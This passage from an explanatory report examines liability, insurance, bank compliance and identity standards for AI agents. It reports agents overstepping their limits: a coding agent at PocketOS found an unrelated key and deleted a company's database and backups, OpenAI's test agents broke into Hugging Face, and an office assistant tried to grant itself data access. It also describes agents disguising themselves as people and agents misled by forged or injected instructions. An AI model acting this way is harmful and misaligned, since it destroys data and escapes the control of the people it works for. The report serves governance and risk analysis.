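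Bloomberg Law warns that some AI insurance policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and that others exclude systems whose behaviour the customer cannot explain. Under the first condition, a company could lose cover if its vendor changes models without telling it. The second could exclude almost any agent that runs on a large language model.

### When many firms lose at once

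Even a well-written policy is worth little if the insurer cannot pay. Consider an insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million because of an agent. Its expected payout is:

*1,000 × 0.01 × $1 million = $10 million a year*

The insurer's expected payout is $10 million whether the firms fail independently or together, but the risk is very different. If failures are independent, the total stays fairly close to $10 million, with about a 0.15% chance of exceeding $20 million. If one fault hits either all the firms or none, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of owing $1 billion.

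Many vendors build agents on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Suppose the 1,000 firms are divided equally among these three model families, and each family independently has a 1% chance of a fault that hits every firm using it. The expected payout is still $10 million, but the insurer now has about a 3% chance of owing at least $333 million.

An insurer must hold enough money in reserve to cover its worst plausible year, and its customers pay for that. If each dollar in reserve costs five cents a year, a $25 million reserve, which is more than enough if failures are independent, adds $1,250 to each firm's premium. A $1 billion reserve adds $50,000, five times the firm's expected loss.

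An update to a shared model might make every agent that uses it easier to deceive, but only firms whose agents can both change account numbers and make payments would lose money this way. Insurers can therefore reduce the danger by requiring separate controls or by limiting how many customers they insure on one model. They could also exclude such events from cover. Claims Journal, citing Jenny Soubra of Verisk, reports that some in the industry are discussing exclusions for cases in which one model or platform contributes to losses at many organisations. Customers would then have no cover for an event that could bankrupt many of them at once.

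### Whether liability and insurance make companies careful

Liability gives companies a financial reason to find risks and build protections before release, as Axios points out. Insurance could make the incentive more precise. Rune Kvist, a co-founder of AIUC, compares it to car insurance, in which drivers with airbags and anti-lock brakes pay less. He told Fortune (2025) that AI systems which pass an AIUC-1 audit could similarly get better terms. The argument has three premises:

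1. Someone puts a price on the losses that agents cause.
2. Insurers can observe how much care their customers take, and charge careful ones less.
3. Companies that cause harm can pay for it.

If all three hold, careless deployment costs more than careful deployment.

Insurers struggle to price the risk from agents because they have few past claims to estimate from and agents change quickly. Silent cover, where a policy neither includes nor excludes losses caused by agents, makes this worse. An insurer that has never asked whether a customer uses agents charges the same premium to a company that checks every new account number and to one that checks none. In much of the market today, premiums therefore don't reward companies for such checks, though the new policies are a start.

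Insurance can weaken the incentive to be careful, which is called moral hazard. The $20,000 control cuts the manufacturer's expected misdirected payments from 0.5 to 0.1 a year, which saves $32,000. Without insurance, the manufacturer gains $12,000 by buying the control. With full insurance at a fixed premium, the manufacturer loses $20,000 by buying it because the insurer gets the entire saving.

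A discount of more than $20,000 would give the manufacturer a reason to buy the control, and the insurer could afford up to $32,000, but the insurer would need to know that the control exists and stays on. With a deductible, the insurer needs less information. If the manufacturer keeps the first $50,000 of each loss, the control saves the manufacturer 0.4 × $50,000 = $20,000 a year, which only covers the control's cost. With a higher deductible, the manufacturer has a reason to buy the control even if the insurer never inspects anything.

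Some insurers examine the AI systems they cover. Armilla includes an independent certification with each policy, and Hindustan Times reports that insurers often simulate an AI system's errors before selling cover. Testudo, by contrast, promised customers a policy without "invasive, time-consuming audits". Asking fewer questions may be the easiest way for an insurer to win customers.

Insurance can also discourage companies from recording problems. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested that an insurer could sometimes deny executives cover against personal liability because of a safety issue reported inside their company. He sees this as a way to enforce voluntary safety commitments, but it would give executives a reason to prevent such reports.

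The largest developers have enough money for most claims. But insurers who specialise in AI put these developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Hindustan Times, while Munich Re's limit is $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, said that cover on the scale these companies want does not exist. A more common problem is small vendors with too few assets to pay claims. A law could require them to carry insurance, but this would work only if insurers were willing to sell it.

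Insurance exclusions weaken the deterrence argument less than one might expect, because a manufacturer without insurance bears its own $80,000 losses and so has a strong financial reason to buy the $20,000 control. Exclusions pose the greatest risk to people whom an uninsured company injures and cannot afford to compensate.

### Two bills in Congress

Haykel, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, sorts proposals for dealing with harm caused by agents into three kinds. The "stick" is liability, which deters companies and compensates victims. The "carrot" is protection from lawsuits for companies that accept audits or disclose more. The "net" is a fund that compensates victims regardless of who was at fault.

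American rules on shared fault can weaken the threat of liability. A user who lost $80,000 and was found equally to blame, perhaps for giving an agent too much access, would recover $40,000 in the 12 states that always divide losses by fault and in 23 others that allow recovery at equal fault. The user would recover nothing in ten other states or in the five jurisdictions where any fault by the claimant defeats a claim. South Dakota has its own rule. Haykel suggests presuming the developer liable when an agent departs from published methods or best practices, unless the developer can show otherwise.

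The AI LEAD Act is one of two US Senate bills that would strengthen liability in other ways. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025. It would class AI systems as products (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025) and let victims bring product-liability claims under federal law (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*).

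Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would extend the federal hacking law to developers of AI agents and to those who run them ("operators"), according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. The U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop violations.

| | AI LEAD Act | AI Agent Accountability Act |
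| --- | --- | --- |
| Basis of liability | A defective product that causes harm | Hacking by an agent |
| What makes a developer liable | The defect | Failing to build reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack |
| Consequences | Civil claims | Civil claims, criminal penalties and court orders |
| The $80,000 payment | Helps only if the Act covers purely financial loss | No effect, because the agent hacked nothing |
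| The Hugging Face incident | Uncertain, because OpenAI was testing its agents, not selling them | OpenAI's safeguards would become the main issue |

Under the newer bill, a claimant suing over the Hugging Face incident would no longer need to prove that OpenAI intended or knew about the break-in. OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking skills, so it would struggle to deny knowing that they might be able to hack. It would instead have to defend its decision to run them with some safeguards off and imperfect isolation.

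The standard for operators is harder to apply. MeriTalk describes an operator who knowingly runs an agent that "recklessly causes" damage, but an agent has no state of mind that a court could call reckless. Hawley wrote, more clearly, that users would be liable if they deployed agents "in a reckless way", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. In law, recklessness usually means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about. The man who asked for a place in a sold-out fitness class would probably not be liable unless he knew that his agent was likely to break into the booking system.

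Companies generally cannot insure against criminal penalties as they can against damages, and nobody can transfer a prison sentence by contract. Criminal penalties would therefore still deter executives whose companies had liability caps and insurance. A developer that had to pay damages under either bill, however, might recover them from a customer through an indemnity, unless the statute or a court prevented it.

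Neither bill had become law by November 2026. Hawley has support from some Democrats, but the White House and much of his own party prefer voluntary commitments (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Senator Richard Blumenthal objected at a hearing that companies could stop honouring a "morally binding" pledge.

### Immunity and no-fault funds

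Haykel gives two examples of incentives that offer developers legal protection, both from 2025. California's SB 813 proposed private bodies that would certify developers after an audit, and certified developers would gain a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A federal bill, the RISE Act, would protect developers when licensed professionals such as doctors relied on their products, if the developers published details of how those products work and fail. The professionals would remain responsible for their own advice.

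Immunity encourages companies to open their records, but it removes one reason to be careful after the audit. Haykel also warns that certifiers might compete by being lenient and that the riskiest developers could decline to take part. He suggests narrower protection, such as a cap on damages or immunity only against customers who chose to use the product. With the second option, a manufacturer that used an agent could not sue the agent's certified vendor, but a neighbour whose shop the agent flooded could.

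A no-fault fund would need to establish only that a harm occurred and that the scheme covered it. The US programme for vaccine injuries works this way and has paid over $4 billion since the 1980s. Agents would be harder to cover because they can cause so many kinds of harm, so Haykel proposes starting with a narrow pilot, perhaps for unauthorised transactions by financial agents. Even a pilot fund would have to decide whether a transaction was "unauthorised" if an agent was allowed to pay $80,000 but sent it to the wrong account.

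Voluntary funds can also lose their safest members. Suppose five careful developers each cause $1 million in claims a year and five careless ones each cause $3 million. If all ten contributed equally, each would pay $2 million. The careful developers would save money by leaving, and the contribution would then rise to $3 million for those who stayed. Compulsory membership prevents this, but careful developers would still subsidise careless ones unless the fund charged by risk. To do that, it would need the same data that insurers lack.

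The US fund for oil spills offers a compromise. It pays victims when the responsible company cannot or will not, and then tries to recover the money from that company. A similar fund for agents could pay a small business within weeks and take over the slow work of tracing the fault. The fund would still have to prove who was responsible, but it could afford experts and lawyers that a single victim could not.

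## How organisations with compliance functions deploy agents

Contracts and insurance determine who pays for the diverted $80,000, but a compliance function might have stopped the payment. A compliance function is the staff responsible for making sure an organisation follows the law and its own rules, and they can block or change a project. Banks and brokers have one because regulators inspect them. At a small manufacturer, the manager who wants the invoice agent may be the only person who decides whether it is safe.

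### From proposal to withdrawal

The OCC (2026), or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises US national banks. In November 2026 it issued a framework to help its examiners assess how banks use AI. No federal bank regulator had published one specifically for AI before, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026). If the manufacturer had a compliance function that worked along similar lines, the invoice agent might go through these steps:

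1. Inventory: the accounts department registers the agent, its vendor, its permissions, who monitors it and how invoices get paid if it stops.
2. Risk rating: reviewers estimate what the agent's worst plausible mistake would cost.
3. Named owner: the head of accounts payable answers for the agent, even if a fault began with the vendor.
4. Limits on access: a written purpose sets out what the agent may do alone, what needs approval and what it may never do. The IT department removes any permission the agent doesn't need.
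5. Testing and sign-off: someone outside the project tests the agent, including with forged e-mails, and can refuse to approve it.
6. Logging: the agent's systems record enough to reconstruct each payment.
7. Periodic review: reviewers repeat the relevant checks every year and whenever the model, tools or permissions change.
8. Withdrawal: the IT department revokes the agent's passwords and keys, keeps its logs and returns the work to clerks.

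The OCC suggests rating an agent by the consequences of failure rather than by how advanced it is. A simple program that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The invoice agent would get a high rating because it moves money.

Mayer Brown advises banks to write testable limits. "The agent handles payments responsibly" is too vague to test, but a programmer can quickly check "the agent may not pay into an account that changed in the past week". Under the OCC's framework, a bank may treat an action outside the approved purpose as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. If the invoice agent correctly paid an electricity bill that nobody had assigned to it, reviewers would still ask how it was able to make the payment.

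That rule would not have caught the $80,000 payment, because the agent was doing its assigned job. A reviewer who considered its permission to edit supplier records separately from its permission to make payments might well have approved both.

### A small company without a review

*How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes how a coding agent deleted the main database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that serves car-rental businesses, on 24 April 2026. The agent, made by Cursor and running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for trying out changes. When it found a mismatch in login credentials, it decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the company's hosting provider. It searched for a key that would allow this and found one in an unrelated file. The founder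 was still restoring service thirty hours later.

In *9 seconds*, Michael Hsu, a former acting head of the OCC, cites a report which found that the database had been vulnerable before the agent was introduced, but that people working at human speed had been unlikely to expose the problem. The backups visible to customers did not offer an independent way to recover, and restoring from the copy kept elsewhere could have meant losing about 90 days of data.

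A compliance review would have helped PocketOS only if it had covered every key the agent could find, including those it was not meant to use. One incident cannot show that small companies fare worse than large ones. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though the company has a large safety staff.

The accounting firm Grant Thornton is building agents for a large commercial bank. According to its *Banking insights* (2026), the agents will let the bank expand its collateralised lending without hiring more people. The firm does not name the bank or describe what the agents may do without approval, so the example shows little about how a bank's controls work in practice.

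### Agents that employees connect themselves

An employee can bypass even a good compliance function. Suppose a clerk connects a personal agent to the accounts mailbox to clear a backlog. The agent is not in the organisation's inventory, so nobody tests it, reads its log or cuts off its access when the clerk leaves.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives a rough idea of how often workers use AI without a company-wide decision. Workers used AI for their own tasks in 23% of US firms, but only 18% of firms used it in a business function, so at least 5% of firms had workers using AI but did not use it in any business function. Some of these workers will have had permission, and most workers who used AI used it to write, analyse documents or find information, which doesn't require an agent.

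If an organisation forbids AI tools, employees may use them secretly. *One of the Biggest AI Risks Is Not Letting Employees Use AI* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, compares this problem to "off-channel" messaging, in which employees of financial firms discuss business by text message rather than on approved systems. It concludes that being too conservative about AI is itself a serious risk.

This argument is stronger for chatbots than for agents. A clerk can type an invoice into a chatbot on a private phone, and no IT department can prevent it. An agent needs access to the mailbox or the payment system, and the company can block outside software from connecting. But an agent that runs on the clerk's own computer may use the clerk's login, and the payment system may not distinguish the agent from the clerk. The company then has to offer an approved agent that the clerk prefers.

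### What financial regulators ask for

US banks have few rules written for agents. On 17 April 2026, three federal regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the statistical models that banks use for tasks such as credit scoring. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, describes several of the steps above, including an inventory and validation before first use. It also calls for "effective challenge", which means criticism from people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them and the standing to get them fixed.

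However, the guidance excludes agents on the grounds that they are new and changing fast. According to a footnote, a bank's ordinary risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance leaves out. American Banker (2026) criticises this for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about agents themselves. The regulators said in OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) that they would soon ask for information about how banks use agents.

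The OCC's November framework covers agents, but it adds no requirements, and banks need not use it to assess themselves, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026). Mayer Brown notes that the framework's wording is permissive, describing what a bank "may" document or "could" consider.

Examiners can still put pressure on banks by asking questions. Tolomia (2026) reports that by mid-2026 the OCC and the Federal Reserve were raising AI in every routine examination, mainly to find out what banks were doing. By October their questions were more specific. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that US regulators were asking what limits banks place on agents, who approves the agents' actions, whether banks can trace agents' decisions and how they would shut an agent down. An examiner could treat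 a bank's lack of answers as poor risk management, even though the bank would not have broken a rule about agents.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees US brokers, discussed agents for the first time in the annual report it published in December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA states that the report creates no new legal requirements. But existing rules on supervision and record-keeping can apply when brokers use AI, as Taft's *AI In The Crosshairs* (2026) explains. FINRA recommends thorough testing and continuing checks of prompts and outputs. It also suggests that brokers consider restricting agents' access and tracking their actions, according to a summary by the consultancy iason.

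Agents may make some existing duties harder to fulfil. A broker that discovers misconduct must find out its cause, its extent and any harm to customers, whether or not the employee used AI (National Law Review's *Internal Reviews Covering the Use of AI by FINRA Associated Persons*). FINRA has warned that an agent's chain of decisions can be difficult to reconstruct (Sheppard Mullin's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks And Use Cases For Agentic AI* (2026)).

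The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees investment advisers, plans to check in its 2027 examinations whether firms' AI controls match what they tell investors, according to National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026). An adviser that promised human approval of every trade would fail that check if an agent placed some trades alone, even profitable ones.

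The Bank of England and the European Central Bank have been pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, Khaleej Times reports. A bank with strict permissions and excellent logs could still be unable to restore its accounts after a failure. PocketOS discovered the same weakness in its backups.

### Agents as employees

Companies already have controls for people who can spend money and make mistakes. In September 2026, Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise, proposed adapting these controls to agents. *Does Your AI Need a Boss?*, ODSC's repost of their article, lists some of these controls, including defined responsibilities, required approvals and training. The table adds some limits of the comparison between people and agents.

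| Control on an employee | Version for an agent | Where the comparison fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Job description | Written limits, backed by permissions | The agent may ignore the text and use any key it finds |
| Manager's approval for large payments | Approval gate in the payment software | The agent may send requests faster than a manager can judge them |
| Training and regular appraisal | Repeated tests, including attempts to manipulate the agent | A new model may behave differently overnight |
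| Warning, suspension or dismissal | Fewer permissions, new settings, suspension or decommissioning | The agent has no salary or career to lose |

Chandrasekhar and colleagues distinguish access from authority. An office cleaner may have a key to every room but no authority to read the files inside. Companies rely on the cleaner to understand this and to want to keep the job. The PocketOS agent gained access to the storage volume when it found the key, but nobody had authorised it to delete anything. Chandrasekhar and colleagues therefore want technical safeguards to back up every important written instruction.

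GRC Report, a publication on governance and compliance, prefers to treat agents as software. It points out that a company cannot discipline an agent or hold it liable. It recommends giving each agent a service account (a login for a program), a human owner and no more access than it needs.

Treating an agent as an employee and treating it as software involve many of the same controls, but they can lead to different decisions about trust. Kate Jones, who heads a forum of British digital regulators, compares an agent to an apprentice who becomes a colleague and finally works independently within a set remit (Mondaq's *Keeping AI Agents From Going Rogue* (2026)). A manager can promote a clerk after a year of correct payments because the same clerk will still be doing the work. If the vendor has just replaced an agent's model, much of the agent's good record comes from the old model. Copies of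 an agent also tend to share weaknesses. A forgery that fools one of 50 clerks will probably not fool the other 49, but it may fool all 50 copies of an agent. For both reasons, it is safer to treat the agent as software and test it again after each change.

The employee comparison works best for controls that don't depend on motives, such as the accountants' rule on dividing duties.

### Whether compliance slows deployment or deepens it

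Some executives think compliance functions hold back the use of agents. Others, including consultants who sell governance services, argue that once companies have good controls, they trust agents with more important work. Surveys offer weak support for both views.

Census Bureau figures show at least that regulation has not kept financial firms away from AI. As of 3 May 2026, 33.9% of firms in finance and insurance used it, compared with 19.8% of all firms and about 14% of retailers. But use was higher, at 39.7%, in the information sector, which includes publishers and software companies and where most firms are not subject to anything like a bank examination.

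Three other differences between sectors could explain these figures:

- Digital work: a loan application already consists of text and numbers that a model can process, while much of a shop's work involves physical goods.
- Firm size: 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI. Large firms are also the ones most likely to employ compliance staff, so a simple comparison could credit compliance with an effect of size. McKinsey's split by company size has the same ambiguity.
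- Money: a rich firm can afford AI tools and compliance staff at the same time.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports AI adoption of 50–60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance. Regulators treat these sectors very differently, so firm size and type of work probably affect adoption more than compliance does. These Census figures cover all AI, not just agents.

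For its *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026), Grant Thornton surveyed 950 senior business leaders between 23 February and 18 March 2026. It found that 78% lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days, though this does not mean they expected to fail. Among the 50 bankers in the sample, 18% were fully confident, 20% were not confident, and about 62% were somewhere in between.

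Among respondents whose organisations had fully integrated AI, 74% were very confident of passing, compared with 7% of those whose organisations were still piloting it. AI-driven revenue growth was also more common with full integration, at 58% against 15%. Grant Thornton concludes that organisations which build governance first can scale faster and perform better.

The Grant Thornton survey cannot show that good governance raises revenue. Its revenue figures compare organisations at different stages of AI adoption, not organisations with good and bad governance, and a company that is only piloting AI has little in operation that could raise its revenue. Grant Thornton writes that fully integrated organisations are ten times more likely to pass an audit, but it measured their confidence and did not audit them. It describes the groups as "the same organizations at different stages of the same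 journey", but it surveyed them only once, so the data do not show whether governance or growth came first. Optimistic executives may also have given favourable answers about both governance and growth.

Even a direct link between governance and revenue growth could arise because rich firms are more likely both to have strong governance and to grow. Suppose 60% of rich firms and 20% of poor firms grow, whatever their governance. Of 100 rich firms, 80 have strong governance, and of 100 poor firms, only 20 do. Then 52 of the 100 firms with strong governance grow (48 rich and four poor), compared with 28 of the 100 with weak governance. Strong governance appears to nearly double the chance of growth, although it has no effect. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also finds that firms which integrate AI more broadly perform better, but successful firms may have more to spend on AI.

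The evidence that compliance slows companies down is also inconclusive. Grant Thornton's *Technology industry* (2026) reports that 81% of technology firms were scaling or fully integrating agents, compared with 38% across industries. The difference may be due to lighter regulation or to agents being especially useful for writing code. Half of the 50 bankers said governance and compliance barriers had limited AI's performance, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. A banker might give that answer because a strict reviewer blocked a useful agent or because weak controls made the bank afraid to use it.

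Both views could be right at different times. Suppose a bank takes 12 weeks to set up controls and approve its first agent, but two weeks for each later one because it reuses the tests and access rules. A company without a compliance function spends four weeks on improvised checks for every agent. The bank has spent more time in total after each of the first four agents, but both have spent 20 weeks after the fifth. After the tenth, the bank has spent 30 weeks and the other company 40.

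The bank loses this advantage if reviews pile up. Grant Thornton warns that central review bodies become bottlenecks as projects multiply. If a committee can handle five proposals a week and receives eight, the backlog grows by 156 in a year. If five of the eight are low-risk and need only a short checklist, the committee can keep up with the other three. Training can also reduce the load. The consultancy Bain describes an online bank that sharply cut last-minute escalations after it introduced quick compliance training and cheat sheets, though this is one company's experience and is not specific to agents.

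To separate the two claims, a large company could introduce compliance review in its divisions at different dates, chosen at random. Researchers would then compare similar agent projects, including abandoned ones, over at least a year. They would need to measure three things:

- the time from proposal to use
- the share of agents that may take consequential actions, such as making payments
- the number of incidents per 1,000 actions

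If compliance review only slows deployment, divisions that have it would take longer to deploy agents and would end up with no more of them in important roles than divisions without it. If review helps organisations use agents for more important work, divisions that have it might start later but would eventually give agents more authority than other divisions do, without having more incidents.

The effect of the federal guidance on models could be studied by comparing banks just above and just below $30 billion in assets. Regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks above that threshold, and the two groups should otherwise be fairly similar. The comparison would work better for credit models than for agents, which the guidance excludes.

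### Paperwork without control

A compliance function can also produce documents without changing what agents do. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the 2011 guidance on bank models led to heavy spending on validation cycles and documentation, and it particularly affected small banks because people applied it more rigidly than intended. In 2025 the OCC had to clarify that it did not require community banks to validate their models every year.

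Paperwork tends to grow because an examiner can confirm in minutes that a policy exists, while testing a control may take days. Companies also have a legal reason to keep documents. Chandrasekhar and colleagues note that well-designed controls can help a company demonstrate responsible governance after an agent misbehaves. A company that cares mainly about its defence in court may put more effort into documenting a control than into making it work.

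The Grant Thornton survey suggests this is a real danger. Among the bankers, 62% said their boards had set AI policies or expectations, yet banks were more likely than any other industry in the survey to describe their controls as untested. Across all industries, only one in five organisations had a tested plan for responding to AI failures. In *Agentic AI adoption outpaces governance in regulated industries*, Hover, of the consultancy Highspring, describes junior employees who are nominally in charge of reviewing AI work they don't fully understand. Such reviewers can sign the form, but they add little to human checks, which already have well-known limits.

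Reviewers who rely on form questions can miss the same problem. The manufacturer's reviewer might ask, "Does the agent have appropriate access?", and the project manager would truthfully answer yes, because the agent needs access to the payment system to pay invoices. A better reviewer would ask someone to change a supplier's account number in a test copy and see whether the agent can pay into the new account.

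Compliance staff can use unannounced drills to check other controls. They can revoke an agent's access and time how long the agent takes to stop, ask for the full history of a randomly chosen payment, or try to restore yesterday's supplier records from the backup. PocketOS could have stated on a form that it had backups, but a restoration drill would probably have shown that they were useless without the main storage volume.

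## Agent identity, shared records and incident reporting

A company's compliance staff can run unannounced drills on its own agents but not on a supplier's. When one company's agent acts on another company's systems, each company controls and records only its own side. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, give an example of two agents that trade in an online marketplace:

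1. A company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. The agent negotiates with a seller's agent for several days.
2. Partway through, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it in the company's access system.
3. The agent checked its limit only when the negotiations began, so it agrees to a price above $10,000.
4. The seller can now ship the goods or commit its own subcontractors, and the buyer cannot cancel the deal alone.

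The seller's log shows an offer and an acceptance, but not that the buyer's agent exceeded its limit. The buyer's log shows the lower limit, but not what the seller has done since. The two agents may also interpret the same message differently. If the buyer's agent takes "deadline" to mean the day the goods arrive and the seller's takes it to mean the day they leave the warehouse, both logs will look correct.

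Reid and colleagues use the term "broken attribution chain" for cases where nobody can join the two companies' records to work out what happened. They propose a shared log in which each company signs the entries for its own agents. The signature would stop a company from later denying that it vouched for an entry, though it wouldn't prove that the entry is true. Simpler measures could have prevented the purchase itself. The agent could have confirmed its limit before closing the deal, or the marketplace could have imposed a cooling-off period.

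Trades of this kind are still rare. Agents from the software company Pactum negotiate for Walmart, but people represent the suppliers. But an agent that shops on an ordinary website already creates a similar problem, because the site's owner may not know who sent it or what it is allowed to buy.

### Three layers of identity

Before dealing with an agent, a seller would want to know three things about it.

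| Question | Evidence that could answer it | Answer in the server purchase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which software is this? | A product name, a version and an identifier for the running copy | The buyer's purchasing agent |
| Who is responsible for it? | A verified link to a person or company | The buyer |
| What may it do? | A current, limited permission | Spend up to $10,000 on servers |

The seller could have had correct answers to the first two questions and still lost the deal, because the agent was relying on an outdated permission.

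A product name is often too broad to identify the software involved. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes identifying each "instance", or running copy. If one customer runs 20 copies of an agent and a malicious web page corrupts one, a shop needs to block that copy without blocking the other 19. It can't do this by customer account, because all 20 copies use the same one. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) adds that an identifier may work only locally. "Agent 14" may identify an agent within the buyer's own systems, but a seller needs an identifier that is unique across companies.

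In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) call the link between an agent and a legal person "identity binding" and compare it to a car's licence plate. Like a plate, it gives an injured person a starting point for finding out who was responsible, but it doesn't settle who was at fault. An employee, their manager and their employer might each bear some responsibility for what one agent did.

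Knowing who sent an agent doesn't show what they allowed it to do. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an office assistant meant to file requests for access to data. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the agent skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself. The article proposes a permission that covers one action and names the agent, the employee, the dashboard and a single request to view it. The permission expires if the agent doesn't use it, and a different dashboard needs a new confirmation.

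FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that when an agent uses an employee's login, the log shows that the employee's account opened a file, but not whether the employee or the agent opened it.

### How a signed web request works

A cryptographic signature can provide part of the answer to the first two questions. It relies on a pair of linked keys, which are long numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Producing a signature requires the private key, but anyone can check it with the public key.

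OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests under a standard called RFC 9421. When it visits a shop, the process runs roughly like this:

1. OpenAI creates the two keys and publishes the public one.
2. The agent prepares a request, such as "open the checkout page".
3. OpenAI's software selects the parts of the request to sign, such as the shop's address, the page and the time.
4. It uses the private key to calculate a signature from those parts, and attaches the signature and a label that identifies the key.
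5. The shop's server looks up the public key and checks the signature against the request it received.
6. If someone has changed a signed part, or used a different private key, the check fails.

A successful check shows that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, or from someone who stole OpenAI's key. It doesn't by itself identify the customer or the running copy, but it leads the shop to OpenAI, which may know who the customer is. It proves nothing about the third layer, so a signed request to buy a $2,000 laptop may come from an agent whose user set a $200 limit.

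Signatures could have prevented the $80,000 payment if the supplier had signed every change of bank details and the manufacturer had rejected unsigned ones. The signature would have to cover the account number, because RFC 9421 lets the sender leave parts of a message unsigned. The fraudster could still announce a new key in the supplier's name, just as he announced a new bank account, so the manufacturer would need to telephone the supplier about any change of key. If the fraudster tricked the supplier's own billing agent into sending the wrong account number, the signature would still be valid.

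### Agents that pass as people

ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index that signed its requests. Staufer and colleagues found that seven published stable labels and ranges of internet addresses that websites could use to recognise them. Any program can copy a label, but a website can check whether a request came from one of the published addresses. Six products instead used labels resembling those of the Chrome browser, along with home or local internet addresses, so that their visits looked like a person's.

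Some vendors defend agents that don't identify themselves. Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser agent, argues that an AI assistant works "just like a human assistant" when it fetches something for its user. A person who sends an assistant to a shop doesn't have to tell the shopkeeper, so on this view an agent shouldn't have to identify itself either. Amazon disagreed and threatened legal action because Comet didn't identify itself.

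Perplexity's comparison is somewhat persuasive when an agent runs a single errand. It is weaker when one user can send a thousand copies of an agent at once, or when a hidden instruction on a web page can redirect all of them. A shop that can't tell agents from people must either accept this risk or put every customer through extra checks.

### NIST's design tenets

In October 2026 Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, published ten principles with three co-authors. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them:

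- Each agent has its own identity, separate from those of the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it.
- Its access is minimal, temporary and easy to revoke.
- People become involved when the stakes rise.
- The rules on what an agent may do stay separate from what it decides to try.
- A tamper-evident record, which the agent cannot alter, shows what it did.

A temporary permission would have helped in the server purchase, because the agent would have received the lower limit when it had to renew. The invoice agent is what security specialists call a "confused deputy", a trusted program that an outsider tricks into using its powers for the wrong party. According to Biometric Update, no single tenet prevents this. Stopping it takes narrow permissions, a clear record of who delegated what, and access decisions that follow fixed rules outside the model.

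NIST concedes that current standards and technology cannot yet meet every tenet. In its earlier concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST was still asking how companies might identify agents at all. The paper drew more than 600 responses. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, also warned against "consent exhaustion", according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. A system that required approval for every small permission would recreate the problem of reviewers who approve everything.

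NIST's first proposal for the project also would not cover outside agents from untrusted sources, though later versions might, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. Under that plan, the manufacturer would have got help with its own invoice agent but little with an unknown agent that contacted it.

### Infrastructure outside the agent

Chan and colleagues address dealings between strangers more directly. They use "agent infrastructure" for shared systems outside the agents that shape what agents can do to others. In their comparison with road safety, training an agent to behave well is like teaching people to drive, while infrastructure is like traffic lights and speed cameras. They propose systems for three purposes:

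- **Attribution:** An agent ID would identify a running copy and could carry certificates, for example about which tools it can use. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) similarly proposes an "agent card" with information about the agent.
- **Interaction:** A website could give agents a separate channel. If malicious instructions began to spread from agent to agent, the website could close that channel while human customers carried on shopping.
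- **Response:** Agents and people could report incidents, and a "rollback" could reverse some of an agent's actions.

A rollback would have let the buyer cancel the servers. But if buyers could cancel at will, sellers would find it harder to plan, and users might supervise their agents less carefully. Chan and colleagues suggest charging for the protection through premiums or deductibles, as insurers do.

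These systems also differ in how many companies must adopt them for them to be useful. A company can benefit from a rollback system even if no other company has one, but an agent ID is useless until other companies recognise it.

Certificates attached to an ID can also be misleading. Chan and colleagues cite the company TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often failed to check them. One study found that the sites it had certified were significantly less trustworthy than those it had not. A careless certifier lets dishonest sites buy a seal, and they have more to gain from one than honest sites that already have a good reputation.

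### The costs of identifying agents

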